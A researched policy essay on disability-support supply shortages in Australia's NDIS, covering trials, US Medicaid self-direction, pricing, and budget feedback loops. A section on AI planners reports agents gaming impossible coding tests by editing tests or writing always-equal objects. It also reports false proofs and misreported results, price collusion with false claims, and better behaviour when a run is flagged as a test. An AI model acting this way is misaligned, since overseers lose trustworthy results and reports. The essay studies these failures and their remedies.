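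This matters for cⱼ, the previous section's variable for the cost of creating an extra hour of supply. The ACT contracts had paid providers $119,927 after about a year and a half, or roughly $3,800 per person per year. If only $237 of that $3,800 was additional, then about 6% of the spending bought support that people would not otherwise have had. A planner that calculated cⱼ by dividing the cost of the contract by the hours delivered would then underestimate it by a factor of about sixteen.

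The APY Lands, a remote Aboriginal region of South Australia, had a different contract. The agency included everyone with the relevant funding unless they opted out, and it paid a single provider for five hours per participant whether or not the provider delivered them. Spending on social and community participation rose by $15,424 a year per person. After allowing for support people would have bought anyway, the evaluators estimated the contract's possible effect at $6,631, or 75%.

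Even that estimate depends on payments for hours of service that may not have been delivered. The NDIS Review also raises this doubt, and adds that parts of the community did not know how the agency collected or acted on feedback about the service. The guarantee protected the provider from the empty appointments that hurt providers in the ACT, but payments no longer showed how much service was delivered. A planner using such a contract would also need attendance records.

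The guarantee was also too small to attract some newcomers. One organisation calculated that it would lose half a million dollars over three years, partly because there was no housing for its staff. The winning provider already had buildings in two of the four regions on offer and bid only for those.

### How much of the gain from pooling is real?

Before-and-after figures can greatly overstate a gain. In the commissioning trials, more than 90% of the apparent gain in the ACT and Tasmania disappeared when the evaluators compared participants with people who had declined. If the $4,982 gain from pooling shrank by the same proportion as the ACT's, it would fall to about $455.

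Some of the gain would probably have happened without pooling. The agency chose people who were using little support, and anyone chosen after an unusually low year will tend to spend more in the next. Budgets were also growing. But it would be surprising if these two factors explained 90% of the gain, because most of the visiting providers had not served these communities before, and people in a town with no speech pathologist are unlikely to get a speech assessment without a visitor. Pooling is the most promising of the three approaches, though nobody knows how much it raised use. The agency could find out by identifying twice as many suitable groups as it can serve in a year and choosing by lottery which go first.

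A payment record from one community also cannot show whether support has grown overall, because a therapist who spends three days in Katherine is not seeing clients elsewhere on those days. Pooling creates some new hours, since therapists travel less when one trip replaces several, but the rest may be hours that people waiting in another town would otherwise have received.

### Letting people hire their relatives

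In an American experiment, people found carers outside the existing workforce. Medicaid usually paid agencies to send carers to people's homes. Between 1998 and 2002, a programme called Cash and Counseling enrolled interested adults in Arkansas, New Jersey and Florida and randomly assigned half of them to continue using agencies. The other half could instead take a monthly allowance and hire anyone they liked, including relatives (Arkansas excluded spouses and legal guardians). Counsellors helped them plan how to spend it.

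Random assignment avoids most of the difficulties in the Australian trials, since the two groups should differ only by chance. For *Effect of Consumer Direction on Adults' Personal Care and Well-Being*, Carlson, Dale and colleagues (2005) interviewed participants nine months after they enrolled. In the table, "older" means 65 and over (60 and over in Florida), and "unmet need" refers to help with daily activities such as bathing and dressing.

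| Group | Any paid care: allowance offered | Any paid care: agency only | Unmet need: allowance offered | Unmet need: agency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, younger | 94.5% | 67.8% | 25.8% | 41.0% |
| Arkansas, older | 94.2% | 78.8% | 35.9% | 36.5% |
| New Jersey, younger | 91.6% | 78.7% | 46.1% | 54.5% |
| New Jersey, older | 93.9% | 81.9% | 44.1% | 57.7% |
| Florida, younger | 76.4% | 64.2% | 26.7% | 33.8% |
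| Florida, older | 94.0% | 91.2% | 42.8% | 46.5% |

The differences are statistically significant except for both measures among older people in Florida and unmet need among older people in Arkansas. The older people in Arkansas did report less unmet need for housework and transport.

Dale and Brown (2005), who studied the costs of the programme, explain why Arkansas gained so much. Its agencies were severely short of workers. Nearly a quarter of the agency-only group received no paid care, and the rest received 68% of the hours to which they were entitled. If those two groups had similar entitlements, agencies delivered only about half of what the state had authorised. People with the allowance could turn to a daughter or neighbour who would never have applied for a job at an agency. The supply limit for each person changed from

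x ≤ s(agency) to x ≤ s(agency) + s(family and friends)

without the state training or recruiting anyone. Among older people in Arkansas who were using the allowance to pay a carer, 79% had hired a relative and 57% a son or daughter.

But those relatives were often helping already. *How Cash and Counseling Affects Informal Caregivers*, another study of the experiment, followed the people who were giving unpaid care when it began. In the Arkansas allowance group, 56% of these caregivers were paid for caregiving during the follow-up. Over two weeks, older people in that group received 4.5 more hours of paid care and 13.8 fewer hours of unpaid care than those in the agency-only group. Total hours did not rise significantly in any group in the three states, and they fell in two. The rule change increased the supply of paid care but not the total amount of care.

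People may have reported less unmet need partly because their help was more reliable. Among younger adults in Arkansas, 8% of those offered the allowance had paid carers who failed to come as scheduled, compared with 29% of the agency-only group. Younger people in Arkansas and New Jersey also became more likely to get help in the early morning, in the evening or at weekends. For someone who needs to get out of bed at seven, two hours of help at that time are more useful than three hours that start at ten. A planner whose objective only adds up the hours delivered would not account for this.

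Some of the improvement might instead reflect how people answered. Participants knew which group they were in, and a family that had started receiving a wage had reason to answer positively. Claims records are less open to this bias, and in Arkansas they show 40% fewer nursing home stays in the allowance group.

The allowance cost more than agency care. In Arkansas, first-year spending on personal care averaged $4,605 per person in the allowance group and $2,349 in the agency-only group. Savings elsewhere, especially on nursing homes, reduced the difference in total Medicaid spending to $1,531 in the first year and $500 in the second, which was not statistically significant. The difference was larger in the other states, where by the second year the allowance group's total costs were $2,379 higher in New Jersey and $2,718 higher in Florida.

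In Arkansas, most of the extra spending on personal care paid for support that the state had already promised. Care for allowance users cost slightly less per month than agency care would have if agencies had delivered their usual share of the authorised hours. A planner that compared only total spending would count it as a saving when agencies sent no one.

An allowance also has to reach people before it can help. Only 39% of older Floridians offered one were receiving it after nine months, partly because spending plans took so long to set up. Mahoney and Putnam (2019) report in *Participant and Caregiver Views of Self-Direction of Home and Community Services* that more than 1.1 million Americans were managing their own services by 2019. Mahoney, Mahoney and colleagues (2019) report in *Unmet Needs in Self-Directed HCBS Programs* that significant unmet need remained even among people with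 the allowance. Their case studies identify health problems, home environments and carers' need for a break.

Hiring relatives works for help with showering, but not for speech pathology. Where relatives can provide the support, an alternative to the NDIS's new budget method would be to pay for their help instead of reducing the person's budget to account for some of it.

### Prices, travel and wages

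A planner can also try to attract supply by paying more. The e61 Institute's work on the 2025 price changes suggests that NDIS providers respond to price, and the thin market trials help to explain why. In regional areas, the rules at the time generally capped the worker travel time a provider could charge for at 30 or 60 minutes, so a therapist who drove three hours could bill for one hour at most. One provider told the evaluators that it would make a drive of about that length only if the coordinator found four or five more participants. Of the providers who had not expanded, 34% blamed travel costs.

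The Tasmanian trial removed that limit by paying the full cost of travel, and therapists made trips to see just one person. Participants' use of therapy barely rose compared with that of people outside the trial, yet some providers expected to leave once the payments stopped. It seems that therapists came because their travel was paid for, but how much work they did there depended on demand.

The evaluators recommend building up pooling rather than raising travel allowances. The NDIS Review objects that the trials never addressed price settings, which it considers an underlying cause of thin markets. Both positions have some merit. A higher allowance pays more for trips that providers already make, whereas pooling pays only for the new visit. But pooling relies heavily on support coordinators, and only 52% of participants in the areas where the agency tried facilitation had funding for one.

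Governments can also save money by lowering price caps. *Saving the NDIS* (Bennett, Emslie and Polaschek, 2026), a submission from the Australian think tank Grattan Institute, argues that this is less likely to affect participants than cutting their budgets. That is probably true where providers earn comfortable margins, but it may not be in a thin market. Suppose a person's $8,000 buys 100 hours at $80, and local providers can offer exactly 100. If the cap falls to $72, the same money would buy 111 hours. But if one provider then leaves and only 60 hours remain, the person loses 40 hours of help even though their budget has not changed.

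A higher price attracts more workers only if it raises their pay or makes new work viable. If a provider charges a capped price of $80 and spends $25 on overheads, it can spend at most $55 on wages and related costs. Raising the cap by 10%, to $88, would let it spend up to $63, about 15% more, but it could also keep the difference. Dale and Brown note that agencies in a tight labour market may be unable to find staff at wages that Medicaid's rates can cover.

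None of these trials changed wages alone, so they do not show how many workers a given pay rise would attract. Pay is only part of the problem in remote places. One provider there paid well above the industry's legal minimum and paid to relocate and train staff, but those staff then left.

Recruitment may also take workers from other public services. In 2023 the NDIA estimated that the scheme would need 128,000 more workers by July 2025, and aged care, veterans' care and mental health services were also short of staff. A planner responsible only for disability could reduce its own shortage by raising wages, without detecting that an aged care provider in the same town had lost its carers. The evaluators suggest that the agencies try commissioning services jointly, which would make that transfer visible.

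### The move to contracts from 2027

Australia's government now plans to use contracts much more widely. From October 2027, only providers on a government panel will be able to offer plan management, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Securing the future of the NDIS for future generations provider FAQs* (2026). A commissioned service will replace current support coordination from July 2028. The government is also consulting on how to commission supported independent living for people who need help around the clock.

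These three supports are not the ones with the most unspent money, and they do not include therapy, where over two-fifths of the money goes unspent. The reasons for the change are mainly quality, oversight and cost, although the department's *NDIS Reforms Consultation Hub* (2026) also mentions the financial viability of supported living providers.

Contracts for supported living could secure places that people don't want. UTS's *What do the proposed NDIS changes mean for people with disability* (2026) says that few details exist, but that the government may buy more low-cost housing in which several residents share a worker. Bennett and colleagues support commissioning but warn against entrenching group homes.

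The change to support coordination is the most likely to affect supply elsewhere, because coordinators organise the groups that bring in visiting providers. The proposed model would have one lead organisation in each region. Pooling could become easier if a region's coordinators worked under one organisation instead of several that would not cooperate. But if the lead organisation also sold other supports, it would have the same incentive to keep competitors out that caused some of the pooling projects to fail.

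Emerge Australia (2026), which represents people with chronic fatigue syndrome and long COVID, fears that the model will reduce choice and displace small providers with specialist knowledge. It asks the government to let participants change workers without losing service, and to treat online support as a standard option. It also proposes a base payment for coordinators, with additions for clients who have greater needs. The base payment would spare coordinators the uncertainty that the ACT providers faced when they hired staff for referrals that never came. The additions would give coordinators a reason to accept clients who take more work.

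## What do AI systems do when their target cannot be met?

A planner told to deliver as many hours as it can always has a workable plan, even if the best one delivers very little. A planner with a fixed target may have none. Suppose officials tell it to give each of the 20 people in the remote district 10 hours of help a week, when local providers can offer 100 hours in total. The plan has to satisfy

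xᵢ ≥ 10 for each person, and Σ xᵢ ≤ 100

Adding up the first condition over 20 people gives Σ xᵢ ≥ 200, which contradicts the second. A visiting team might eventually supply the missing hours, but the thin market trials suggest that this takes time and doesn't always work. Meanwhile, the planner could respond in four ways:

- It could report that the target is infeasible, because it requires 200 hours and only 100 exist.
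- It could schedule 5 hours for each person and report that everyone is 5 hours short.
- It could schedule all 200 hours, half of them with no worker to provide them.
- It could meet the target on paper, for example by recording a ten-minute phone call as an hour of support.

The budget formulas compared earlier in effect take the third option, because they contain no information about supply. An AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, could take any of the four options. Researchers have measured what agents do when their target cannot be met, mostly with large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.

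### Planning problems with no solution

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of four language models on 50 planning tasks, such as moving patients between hospital beds or assigning web traffic to servers. Ten of the tasks had no solution. The researchers made one unsolvable, for example, by lowering a server's capacity below the demand it had to absorb, a shortage like the remote district's. On every task, the models had the option of answering that it was unsolvable. A program checked every action against a formal description of the task, which the models did not see.

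Each model attempted every task with nine prompting methods or agent designs. The models recognised that a task was unsolvable in 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks (8.9%). When they had to write out a whole plan in advance, more than half of their successes came from a single task, in which a robot could never pick anything up. In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, the models wrongly gave up only once.

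So a warning from one of these models is worth taking seriously, but the absence of a warning is very weak evidence that a plan is feasible. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 support plans are infeasible, and a model detects them at the same rate. It flags about 18 and misses 182. Almost 19% of the plans it does not flag are infeasible, compared with 20% of all the plans.

The third response was the most common. When the models acted step by step in a simulation and failed to recognise that a task was unsolvable, about nine in ten of those tasks ended with the model trying something the rules did not allow.

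The four models were versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which are well behind today's best, and the researchers deliberately left out models trained to reason at length. Language models have become much better at ordinary planning since the first tests. On PlanBench, an early benchmark, they rarely solved standard problems and failed completely when researchers disguised the names of objects and actions. The best recent models have closed much of the gap with specialised planning software on standard problems, according to *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), although disguised names still cause large drops in performance.

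Recognising that a problem has no solution seems to be a partly separate skill from solving problems. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier result in which o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, identified only 27% of unsolvable block-stacking problems as unsolvable. In *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025), the best model produced valid plans for 77% of problems, but every model had difficulty identifying the ones that had no valid plan.

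How well a model copes also depends on why the task is impossible. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that models generally coped much better with a contradiction stated in their instructions than with missing information, which they often made up. Of the models tested, GPT-5 was the most robust on unsolvable tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly when the researchers removed a tool that the task required, and open-source models tended to go ahead without it. A town with no speech therapist is closer to the missing tool than to the stated contradiction. Nothing in a participant's file conflicts with a plan for 40 hours of therapy, so a model that reads only the file has no evidence that the therapy is unavailable.

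### Passing the test without doing the task

Those experiments gave the models no reward for pretending to succeed. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied what models do when they can appear to succeed without doing the task as written. They took coding tasks with unit tests, short programs that check whether code gives the right results, and changed the tests to contradict the written task. For example, if the task required an answer of 2, the altered test might accept only 3. In a second version, they kept the original test and added one that contradicted it.

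The researchers told the agents to follow the written task and leave the tests alone. An agent could pass only by breaking these instructions, so the researchers call the share of tasks it passed its cheating rate. To make sure the tasks were impossible, they discarded any altered test that a correct solution could pass. This left 349 tasks involving repairs to real software in each version.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On a set of self-contained programming puzzles with one altered answer, it passed only 2.9%. More capable models generally cheated more, though the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cheating was also more common on tasks whose original versions were easy, so difficulty alone does not explain it.

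Some agents edited the tests. Others obeyed the ban on editing them but found another way to pass. One test required a single value to equal two different pieces of text. GPT-5 wrote a new type of object that counted as equal to any text, so both checks passed. Another agent's code counted how many times the test had called it and changed its answer on the second call.

These solutions can be hard to spot afterwards. When Zhong and colleagues used Claude models to review the transcripts for cheating, the models caught 86% to 89% of it on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the software repairs. In one case they missed, Claude Opus 4.1 had justified following the faulty test by citing "backward compatibility", which sounds like good engineering practice but contradicted the task.

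### What newer models do

Anthropic's May 2025 safety report on its model Claude Opus 4 describes a case close to the third response. The model worked out in its private reasoning that a theorem could not be true, then submitted a proof that looked reasonable. Taucher's *System card* (2025), a forum post, quotes the example.

Later models do this kind of thing less often. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the share of impossible tasks on which models resorted to a shortcut:

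| Model and type of task | Ordinary instructions | Instructions not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer screen | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, using a computer screen | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Telling a model not to cheat helped in three of the four cases. In the fourth, Opus 4.6 took shortcuts more often. That may be chance, but it is a reason not to rely on instructions alone.

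The second response, delivering part of the work and disclosing what was left undone, depends on the agent describing its own work accurately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model falsely claims to have finished a task less often than its predecessors, but is more willing than recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert something false if it judges the harm to be small.

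*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the most recent figures, from a benchmark still in development that places agents in settings where they can take an obvious shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, in about 30%.

Some of Fable 5.2's good behaviour may depend on signs that it is being tested. In one setting where it often cheated, peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. With the same sentence, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also sometimes misreported its solutions, giving figures that differed from those in its code. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the benchmark result holds up, a government that tested a planner before using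 it could see better behaviour in the test than it would get afterwards, so it should also check a sample of real decisions.

### Shops with something to deliver

Coding agents can check their results entirely on a computer. AI-run shops are a closer comparison to support planning because they also depend on goods and people elsewhere.

In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine business. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, and then could not stock the machine. It looked for a support team that did not exist, emailed imaginary executives about a "critical business failure", and declared the business closed. The simulation kept charging the daily fee, which the model also complained about. The model had reported a failure, which is the first response, but the report was wrong because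 the goods were on their way and it only had to wait.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a later trial in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small, real store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent lost money, and at one point it promised to deliver products in person while wearing a blue blazer, although it had no means of delivering anything. Its instructions, quoted in Simon Willison's *Project Vend*, gave the store's capacity as about 30 of each product and included a request not to order far more than that. The capacity limit was therefore only a written instruction, whereas the software in the calculations described earlier enforces such a limit on every plan.

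*Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Anthropic gave its AI shopkeeper newer models and let it see its stock. The business ran better, but Anthropic also added other tools and AI agents to work with it, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the stock data.

*AutoVend* (2026) tests a network of simulated machines that share a warehouse. Every restocking requires a paid visit, and customers can't buy anything that is still in the warehouse. In this respect the warehouse stock resembles the spare specialist housing in Perth. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple rule-based program for controlling stock, apparently because they were worse at keeping track of what was on each shelf.

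Higher profits do not necessarily mean better conduct either. On Vending-Bench 2, a later version of the simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $8,017, 46% more than the previous record of $5,478. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model also colluded on prices and made false claims. The target here was achievable, so an impossible target isn't the only reason an agent might satisfy the measure in ways its designers dislike.

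### An answer of "cannot be done"

Zhong and colleagues tested a simple remedy for cheating on impossible tasks. In their main experiment, an agent submitted its code, the system ran the tests, and if any failed the system reported the failures and let the agent try again. The instructions already told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. But the system had no way to accept that as an answer, and went on returning failed submissions. The researchers changed this as follows:

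1. They told the agent to submit the phrase "flag_for_human_intervention" if it found an error in the task.
2. The agent then worked as before, with the same files and tools.
3. If it submitted the phrase, the system ended the run immediately, with no more failure messages.
4. The researchers counted how many impossible tests the agent still passed, and also ran the original, solvable tasks to see whether it gave up on those.

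GPT-5's cheating rate on the repair tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, or from about 188 tasks to 31. The rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Success on the solvable tasks fell only slightly. The change made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

The table compares this with the effect of stricter instructions, which told agents to stop if a test was faulty and not to force their code to pass it.

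| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Puzzles | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | Software repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Software repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Permitted exit | Software repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
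| Permitted exit | Software repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Changing the wording of the instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on small puzzles but did little on realistic work, where offering an exit was far more effective. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero but also reduced legitimate performance somewhat. Letting agents read the tests but not change them avoided that loss, though it stopped only the agents that cheated by editing the tests. A support scheme could similarly let the planner read the record of delivered hours but not alter it.

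The option to report that a task was impossible helped a great deal here, but the models in the planning experiment had such an option and hardly used it. The difference is probably that GPT-5 and o3 could already detect the contradiction in the files but lacked an accepted way to report it. The older models mostly failed to detect that their tasks were impossible, so the option was of little use to them.

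### Checking the plan from outside

A second remedy is to give that job to separate software. In LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes a plan and an external checker tests it against explicit rules. The checker lists any violations, and the model revises the plan until it passes. For the remote district, one rule would be that the plan cannot exceed the 100 hours that providers can offer.

The checker should not be a second copy of the same model. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had a second copy review each of an agent's actions before the agent took it. This agent recognised none of the unsolvable tasks. On the solvable ones, forbidden actions ended 66% of its attempts, compared with 67% without the reviewer, and it ran out of time much more often. The reviewer saw the same history as the agent and could not inspect the simulated world. The researchers conclude that a sound checker should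 block forbidden actions, but they did not test whether agents would recover after being blocked. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) likewise recommends combining language models with formal verification, after finding that newer reasoning models still struggled in domains with complicated dependencies between actions.

A checker that only accepts or rejects plans has a weakness when the target is impossible: it will reject every plan the model proposes, and the loop will never end. A solver can do more, because it can prove that no plan exists. When the conditions are linear, as in the remote district, there is always a simple proof. Some weighted sum of the conditions produces a contradiction, a result known as Farkas' lemma. In this case every weight is 1 and the contradiction is

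200 ≤ Σ xᵢ ≤ 100

An official can check that by hand without understanding how the solver works.

The solver can also calculate the second response, partial delivery with the shortfall disclosed. It adds a variable uᵢ for the hours that each person goes without, replaces the target with

xᵢ + uᵢ ≥ 10

and minimises the total of the uᵢ. The answer is 100 missing hours a week. Several plans achieve that total, including one in which ten people get all their help and the other ten get nothing. If the solver also minimises the largest individual shortfall, everyone gets 5 hours.

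All of this depends on the rules and data being right. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) found problems in a trip-planning benchmark's official answers, which counted a travel day as time spent in both places. A checker built on those answers could reject a realistic itinerary. A support planner's checker would make a worse mistake if its list of providers included a clinic that had closed.

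Making current supply data available is also not enough, because agents may not check it. In the step-by-step part of the planning experiment, agents could ask for the current state of the world at any time, and their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. They checked before only 7.3% of their actions, and in 58% of the runs in which they took any action, they never checked. If a planner is meant to use live vacancy data, the scheme would do better to run the check automatically on every plan.

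### Omission and exploitation in budget-setting

Most of the tools that now set entitlements are fixed formulas, so they do not search for loopholes. If one grants a child 40 hours of speech therapy in a town where the visiting therapist has only ten, this is because nobody included supply in the formula. It will make the same mistake for every child in the town, whether or not anyone is scoring it.

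The coding experiments are therefore weak evidence about the formulas in use today, and we should not expect Arkansas's or the NDIS's formula to behave like GPT-5. The planning experiments are more relevant because a language model that overlooks an impossible target leaves people in the same position as a formula that cannot represent such a target.

A system that learns from a score, or plans its own actions to reach one, can make the old mistake, but it also adds a second risk, exploitation, in which it finds ways to make its score look good. Suppose a scheme scores such a planner on the share of participants who receive their first service within 30 days. In a town with no therapists, the planner might learn to put a small, easily bought item in every plan, such as an hour of cleaning. The score would improve, but the children would still have no therapy. This could happen without anyone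 programming it or the planner intending to deceive, simply because plans that included cleaning had scored well in the past.

Anthropic's September system card describes a similar training failure. Some environments for teaching the model to use a computer accidentally rewarded it for guessing login details, and the model then took related shortcuts in environments it had not trained on. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training. A national AI planner could likewise learn a shortcut from a loophole in one region's data and then apply it in every region.

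The second risk is greater when the planner can do more. A model that only outputs a dollar figure for each person, and cannot access the records officials use to score it, has few ways to cheat. An agent that drafts plans, books providers, records visits and closes cases has many more, including the ten-minute phone call. A coding agent gets test results within seconds, but a budget planner may not get data on whether support arrived for months. It is therefore less likely to find a loophole while working on one person's plan than during training on thousands of past plans.

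Omission and exploitation also have different remedies. Supply data and an enforced limit address omission, and they would help a formula as much as an AI system. An exit and protected records address exploitation. Adopting only the exit would achieve little, because a planner with no information about local providers would seldom have grounds to use it.

The option to report that a target cannot be met also requires someone who can act on the report. In coding, the person who receives it can correct the faulty test in a few minutes. Under the NDIS's new method, the official who approves a plan cannot change the total, and no one has the job of finding a therapist when a planner reports that a town lacks one. Unless the agency gives someone that job and the money to do it, an accurate report would leave the participant with the same unusable budget.

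## Why can the planner's own figures look healthy while people go without?

If nobody acts on a report that support is unavailable, the shortage can disappear from the planner's own figures. A planner that learns from spending may shrink budgets until they match what people manage to buy. People who go without support may also end up in hospital or need care from relatives during the working week, and these effects are recorded by a different organisation or not at all.

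### When this year's spending sets next year's budget

Suppose a person needs 10 hours of support a week and seeks all of them, but local providers can offer only 5. The planner sets each new budget halfway between this year's budget and this year's spending, which looks like a cautious way to trim unused money. With both measured in hours,

next budget = (b + x) / 2, where x = min(b, d, s)

| Year | Budget | Delivered support | Utilisation rate | Unmet need |
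|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5 | 67% | 5 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 5 | 80% | 5 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 5 | 89% | 5 |

The gap between budget and supply halves every year, so the utilisation rate climbs towards 100%. An official who watched only that rate would think the planning was improving, even though the person still goes without half the help they need.

If a second provider opens at the start of the fourth year and supply recovers to 10 hours, the person can still buy only 5.6, because that is all the budget covers. They spend it all, and the average of 5.6 and 5.6 is 5.6, so delivery stays at 5.6 hours. The shortage of workers has ended, but the budget now limits the person's care almost as much as the shortage did. Nobody can spend more than their budget, so this rule can lower a budget but never raise it.

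A shortage that comes and goes does lasting damage for the same reason. If supply alternates between 5 hours in a bad year and 10 in a good one, a person with a fixed budget of 10 hours receives 7.5 on average. The averaging rule cuts the budget after each bad year and never restores it in good years, so the person receives an average of only 5.3 hours in the fifth and sixth years.

The rule would also widen existing gaps. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Reforms* (2026), an analysis of the changes to the NDIS, cites agency figures from 2021 in which participants' average budget was $55,700 in the most advantaged tenth of areas and $51,300 in the least advantaged tenth, a gap of 9%. People in poorer areas also tend to use a smaller share of their budgets. If they used 60% and people in the richest areas used 70%, one round of averaging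 would widen the gap to 15%.

### Does the NDIS cut budgets that people don't spend?

Some participants told the NDIS Review that they feared underspending would lead to a smaller budget. In a later version of its analysis, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) says it considered cutting community participation budgets in line with how much each person had used in the past. It dropped the idea because people in thin markets would lose money for failing to buy services that did not exist. It also thought the spending data were too incomplete.

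Another option, which the government also did not choose, was to freeze most participants' budgets at their 2025–26 spending level. If that meant each person's own spending, it would have had the same effect as the averaging rule but faster, cutting the person in the example from 10 hours to 5 in one step.

The government says in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *About the changes to the NDIS* that plan renewals will not follow the rule. From February 2027, a plan that reaches its reassessment date will renew at the level for which the agency assessed the person, adjusted for current prices. Low spending on the old plan will not reduce the new one.

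Average budgets also suggest that there has been no large downward spiral. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing reports that 17% of plans had an unscheduled reassessment in 2025, and that those plans grew by 21% on average. Total budgets for therapy and similar supports grew by 11.5% over the year, and the department complains that these budgets often don't shrink when people gain skills.

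This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people ask for a reassessment when they want more money. The 21% is a poor guide to how often people underspend, ask for nothing and then receive a smaller plan at the scheduled date. The agency does not appear to publish how often its staff reduce a budget because money was left over. It could find out by comparing participants with similar needs and checking whether those whose provider had closed received lower budgets next time.

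Fear of a cut can distort the figures even if the agency never makes one. Someone who hurries to spend $3,000 before a plan ends raises the utilisation rate, whether or not they needed what they bought.

It has also become harder to get a budget raised. Since 27 August 2026 the NDIA has accepted requests for early reassessment only from participants and their formal representatives. The participant must have had a significant and ongoing change in their functional capacity and support needs, or in their living, education, work or informal support arrangements. A recovery in local supply, such as a therapist arriving in town, is not one of the listed changes, so a person whose budget has fallen below need for any reason cannot use it as a ground for asking to have the money restored.

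### Spending mistaken for need in American health care

The best measurement of this kind of error comes from a hospital. Many American health systems use software to pick out patients with complex needs, who then get extra nurses, appointments and help managing their illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients.

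The software scored patients by predicting what their care would cost over the next year. The hospital automatically considered anyone above the 97th percentile for the extra help. The software did not use race, and its cost predictions were about as accurate for Black patients as for white ones.

But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, largely because they had more trouble getting care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected, the share of automatically considered patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

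They then trained new models on the same hospital's data with different targets. When a model predicted total cost, Black patients made up 14% of the top-scoring 3%. When it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, they made up 27%. Changing the target almost doubled their share, though the patients and the quality of the records stayed the same.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then developed a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the software, to show that the software did not discriminate or else stop using it.

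A support planner that predicted spending would make this mistake about anyone who has trouble finding a provider. However, the study measured only one round of scoring, so it does not show a gap growing from year to year. The gap would grow only if the score changed what people spent next, as a budget does.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Computer scientists call this performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the theory. The model changes the data on which its makers then judge it, whereas a weather forecast does not change the rain. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model, and "performatively optimal" if no other model would have a lower error when each is judged on the data it produces.

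Suppose the planner forecasts a person's spending and makes that forecast the budget. Its squared error is

(b − min(b, d, s))²

With demand at 10 hours and supply at 5, the forecasting error is zero for every budget from 0 to 5. Even a planner that granted nothing would forecast spending perfectly. If supply recovers to 10, every budget from 0 to 10 has zero error, so the planner cannot tell from its forecasting record that 5.6 hours is worse than 10.

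Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the error function, and β is the limit on how fast its slope can change. In the budget example, spending below the supply limit moves one for one with the budget, so ε is 1. For squared error, γ/β is also 1. Because the two are equal, the condition just fails, and there is a range of stable budgets instead of only one. Which of them the planner settles on depends on the first budget and on how bad the worst shortage was.

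A small experiment would help the planner detect budgets that are too low, which more data of the same kind would not. Each year, the planner could choose some participants at random and restore their full assessed budgets, whatever they had spent before. Their spending would not change while their town had no provider. Once one opened, they would start to buy more than their neighbours, which would show that the neighbours' budgets were too low.

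### Where the missing support turns up

Families usually absorb a shortage first, often on the same day. When a mother stays home from work because no carer came, there is no invoice to record it. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) measures unpaid care in a national survey, but the government's 2026 analysis still relied on results from 2022. The NDIA asks families about paid work when it reassesses plans, and the share in work has risen from 48% to 54%. That share can rise even as some parents give up hours, and it doesn't show whether relatives who already had jobs are now working on less sleep.

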